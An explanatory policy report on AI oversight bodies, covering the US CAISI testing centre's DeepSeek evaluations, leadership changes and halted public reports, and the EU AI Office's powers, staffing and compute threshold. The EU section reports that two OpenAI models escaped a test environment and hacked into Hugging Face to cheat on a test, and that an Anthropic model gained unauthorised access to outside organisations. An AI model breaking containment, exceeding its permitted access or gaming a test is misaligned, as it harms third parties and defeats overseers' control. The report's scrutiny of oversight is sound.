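In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, and this time it reported how far the model trailed its American rivals. To combine tests of different difficulty into one score, the staff borrowed a method from school examinations. They treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumed that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In symbols,

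p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets analysts compare models that did not all take the same tests.

The staff put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. These are some of the separate results:

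| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software tools in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

(The staff estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the challenges.)

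DeepSeek nearly kept up on the first two tests in the table, which are public, but fell well behind on the last two, which use tasks that developers have mostly not seen. This is probably partly because a company can train a model towards a public test, even without meaning to. DeepSeek's own report rated V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while the centre rated it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The centre's mission includes promoting American AI, which gives it an interest in finding such a gap, but its staff had committed to their list of tests in advance, so they could not choose the ones DeepSeek would fail.

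The centre's estimate of an eight-month lag is the closest it has come to publishing a forecast, though it did not present the figure as one. If the lag holds, a Chinese model that anyone can download will match GPT-5.5 around the end of 2026. The lag may be shorter for hacking, because the British institute judged V4 Pro to be only four to seven months behind on that skill.

### A director for four days

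Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in Transformer, an AI policy publication whose main funder also supports work on AI safety, links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, Lutnick also invited Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre at about this time.

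Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements to have their models tested. But the Commerce Department removed its web notice about the agreements the same month, without explanation.

In June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The centre's staff had apparently tested the model concerned days earlier. Transformer found that their results seem to have had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.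 Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

This was the most drastic step the government had taken against an AI model, and its own testers had little part in the decision. It would have been difficult to do much better with a few days' notice, but the officials who made the decision did not have to wait for the centre's advice or explain why they had disregarded it.

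Fall resigned in July after about three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in, so the centre's acting head also runs NIST.

### The end of public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of advanced models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that CISA could cope, because the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the testing centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

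Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two men to allow publication where possible. Members of Congress asked more questions in August.

By then the pause had lost much of its original justification. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* on 4 August that the White House had completed the voluntary framework Trump had ordered in June for testing models' hacking ability before release. Yet the Associated Press found in November that the centre had still not resumed its reports.

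The framework is secret too. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under freedom of information law. The administration then declined to hand over the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the framework covers, what score would worry the government, or whether participating companies have promised to do anything if their models fail.

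The centre still publishes guidance on how to test AI models, but it no longer publishes what it finds when it tests them. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Earlier that year it published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on running and reporting tests so that others can repeat them.

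### Closer to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials.

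Supporters think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The hope for prominence is reasonable, because in June the people who decided what to do about Anthropic's models worked in or near the White House, and the centre, several layers down in the Commerce Department, struggled to reach them. In Britain, the AI institute's directors could get a warning to the prime minister within a day. More money is less certain, because Congress sets most of the centre's budget.

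Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan experts could shape policy for the public. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the critics are extrapolating from past events, since the White House had already removed one director and the administration had stopped the reports. Companies also have influence with the administration. Trump responded to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control by asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

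Both sides could be right. Andrew Marshall reported directly to the defence secretary, which gave his Pentagon office unusual influence for four decades but also let a later secretary close it with a memo. The centre would be in a weaker position than Marshall was, because its senior officials would work apart from the staff who run the tests. Warnings might reach the president's advisers faster while the public learned less about them.

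### Why nobody outside can score it

As with the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, secrecy keeps outsiders from counting the centre's misses and false alarms. Suppose the centre privately warns officials about ten models in a year. Four of the warnings prove right, and two other models cause harm that the centre did not expect. If officials later release three of the correct warnings, the public sees three hits and no mistakes, although only 40% of the warnings were right and the centre missed two of the six dangerous models.

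Secrecy can also make a good unit look bad. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models in mid-2026 listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The documents don't show whether the centre found nothing or found many weaknesses and told the companies privately, so the comparison is weaker evidence of the testers' skill than it seems.

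It is reasonable to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help criminals. In its DeepSeek reports, the centre published scores but kept some of its test tasks private, which is a workable compromise. If even scores are too sensitive, auditors with security clearances could compare the secret warnings with what happened and publish only the totals. The Government Accountability Office already does classified work for Congress and could do this.

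### Money and staff

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus administrators, so the American centre probably has a few dozen people, too few to easily spare three of its leaders.

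OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a competent tester because it worries about its own products, or because it would rather deal with a friendly federal tester than with many state laws. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the House's budget rules would allow. A draft of a broader bill would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Neither bill would make companies act on the centre's findings. A legal footing would make the centre harder to abolish, though the Treasury's Office of Financial Research had one and still faced cuts of about two thirds.

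### Answers to the four questions

The centre's staff saw that attackers could hijack AI agents, and they measured how poorly DeepSeek's models resisted hijacking. Both findings were specific and had dates attached. In their published work, they did not warn of the jump in AI models' hacking skills in spring 2026, which the British institute measured and reported. It is unknown whether they warned officials privately or how many false alarms they raised.

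The centre's staff published their work on agent hijacking early, when few companies depended on agents. By June 2026 Senator Budd was listing such attacks among the threats to American technology, though he did not credit the centre with the idea. The reports on DeepSeek gave almost no advance warning about its models, because people could already download them. The centre had days of lead time on Anthropic's models in June.

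NIST lists an agreement for the centre to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI products before federal offices use them. This is the clearest way for the centre's tests to affect a decision. They could keep a weak model out of government, but no published case shows that they have. The centre seems to have had little influence on the biggest decisions of 2026.

Transformer reported that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow their developers' intentions. But three people have headed the centre since April 2026, and none has served as permanent director for more than four months. The testers have so far kept working under each of them, whereas the departure of its director left the Securities and Exchange Commission's risk office with one employee.

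## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the 2024 AI Act. It can demand information from the makers of advanced AI models, and companies that refuse risk a fine. The British and American testers have no comparable power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute relies on the companies' goodwill. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as legislators had planned, so its record as an enforcer covers only four months.

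### What the office can do

The rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Their makers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations during the first year. Every maker must document its model and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, the maker must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents to the office.

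*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand documents. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it require a company to fix a problem or, in the worst case, withdraw the model from the European market. A company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding, much as the British competition regulator did with Google's plan for cookies.

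The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% limit for that.

### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, thought the requests marked the end of a very cooperative period.

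The office faced a harder case that summer. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

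The Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, states that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

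As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation, a fine or a recall under the new powers. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

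Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during testing. But The EU AI Act Newsletter describes the duties on systemic risk as covering a model's whole life, including pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, insisted in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). If the companies win the dispute over the exemption, the office's powers will be strongest over models that people can already use and much weaker over the unreleased models that would give it the earliest warning.

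The office is also still deciding how outsiders should examine a model. In November it asked experts for ideas on "embedded evaluations", in which independent testers work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists basic questions for a workshop in January 2027, such as who would qualify and what the testers could publish. Embedded testing could reveal much more than the tests the British institute runs over the internet, but the office has had the legal power to evaluate models for months without settling on a method.

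### Sixty outside experts

The office's formal warning system is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and reasons for the panel's suspicion. The Commission then informs the AI Board, where the member states meet, and may use any of its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, which could give the panel evidence that companies would not normally show outside scientists.

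The Commission was slow to set the panel up. It invited applications in June 2025, closed the call that September and established the panel on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*. By then the rules for systemic-risk models had applied for ten months, and enforcement began two months later.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. A November notice from the European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, describes members as still working out the scope of their first projects and mentions no alert. The special meeting came almost three months after the Hugging Face attack,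 so in this case the panel helped investigate an incident it had not warned about.

Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. The panel can include at most three nationals of any one country, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Of the 60 members, 47 are listed under EU countries and 13 under others, including two Americans and two Britons. Most work in universities. Some run or work for organisations that test AI models, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The office recommends Apollo's principles for embedded evaluations as a model for proposals. Members from testing organisations know model testing best, but their organisations could gain business if the office required more outside testing. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least look for such conflicts.

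The office's own staff also scan for new developments. In November they briefed two advisory bodies on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026; Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Neither source includes the findings, so outsiders cannot assess their accuracy.

### A number as an early warning

The office cannot examine every model closely, so the Act sets a threshold to pick out those that need attention. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve computers well before a large training run, so the office can learn of a model before it is trained. The British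 fertility regulator gets similar notice of embryo research from licence applications.

Legislators agreed on the computing threshold in December 2023. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and few other models had come close. The threshold was therefore a reasonable way to identify the most capable models of the time. It works as a forecast only if dangerous models still need that much computing in the future.

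DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models the American centre later tested, showed within 13 months that they might not. Engineers can estimate the operations used to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable values) active at each step and by the number of word fragments in the training text. According to its technical report, DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments:

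6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computation set as the Act's threshold for systemic-risk models. In January 2025 it released R1, which it built by training V3 further at about a twentieth of V3's cost. R1 came close to o1, one of OpenAI's best models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. The threshold therefore missed, or came close to missing, a systemic-risk model, which the Act defines as one whose abilities match those of the most advanced models.

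The threshold also raises false alarms. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, many of which newer models had already surpassed. The count is approximate because companies rarely publish their figures.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier models has a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would not cover those models. The EU's lower threshold may still cover them.

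It may not catch their imitators. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that training was becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the operations needed to match GPT-4 would fall quickly:

| Years after GPT-4 | Operations needed to match it | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 200% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 33% |
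| 2 | 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6% |
| 3 | 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1% |

The later rows are rough, since nobody knows whether the rate holds for models that small. But the same arithmetic applies to newer models. If a company trained a dangerous model in 2026 with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a rival could match it in 2027 with slightly less than the threshold. The threshold also doesn't count the computing a model uses after training, when it can often solve harder problems by working on them longer.

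The Commission can change the threshold, or add other measures such as test scores, without a new Act. It does this by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Over six months, a sixfold yearly gain would make training about 2.4 times as efficient, so the procedure is fast enough to keep up if the Commission uses it regularly. Choosing the threshold is still difficult, because a higher one would miss more small but capable models and a lower one would cover more harmless ones.

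Under the Act, a company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. The panel is therefore supposed to catch models that the threshold misses. Its members would have to notice the abilities of a model like R1 themselves, probably after its release, because a maker that stays below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone.

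### Finding the staff

When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people. By July 2026 the office had 145, but only about half worked on enforcing the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Most of the other 73 promote the use of AI or support European research and industry. The office therefore both promotes and regulates AI, as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did for nuclear power.

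Published counts of the safety team differ slightly. Stan put it at 36 in July, while Virkkunen had told Parliament in a written reply that it had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By either count, the team is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff.

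The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has advertised them as contract posts and puts the expected number at about 40. The EU's staff rules usually limit such contracts to a total of six years. They also tie pay to fixed grades and normally require citizenship of a member state, which excludes most British and American specialists. The panel has looser nationality rules, so the office can get advice from people it could not normally hire.

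Critics doubt that the increase will be enough. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about 50 more than the two teams would have after the expansion. The Commission competes with companies for scarce specialists and plans to draw on AI safety firms as well as the panel (Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)). In August the Commission announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the panel (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

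With so few people, the office has to choose which risks to pursue. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that staff should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned Bertuzzi against devoting everything to hacking and loss of control at the expense of people's rights. Each has a case, but a team of 38 would struggle to do both.

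Pressure from Washington could narrow the choice further. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The office's legal powers mean it does not have to depend on the companies' goodwill, but almost all the companies it most needs to investigate are American, so using those powers may provoke US retaliation.

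### Answers to the four questions

The EU identified the right kinds of danger. In July 2025, its code of practice for model makers, which independent experts drafted, named loss of control and cyberattacks among the main risks, and the Hugging Face incident involved both. The threshold picked out the largest models, but it missed R1 and has probably flagged many that no longer need much attention. The panel has published no alerts, so nobody can yet count its hits or false alarms.

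The code came out a year before the incident, early enough for OpenAI, which had signed it, to prepare. But its warning was general, and the office had no power to check how OpenAI had responded until the week after the attack became public. Notices about large training runs should give the office months of lead time on new models, but outsiders can't confirm this unless the Commission publishes some of the dates.

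The AI Office put the expert panel's questions into formal requests to companies within weeks of the panel's October meeting. Companies that ignore the requests face a fine, whereas the British institute could not have demanded the same answers.

The office reached its planned size in about two years, but most of its staff do not study the most advanced models. It has continued its work through a change of commissioner, and only new legislation could remove the Commission's duty to enforce the AI Act. But the Act sets no minimum number of staff, so the safety team's growth depends on each year's budget.
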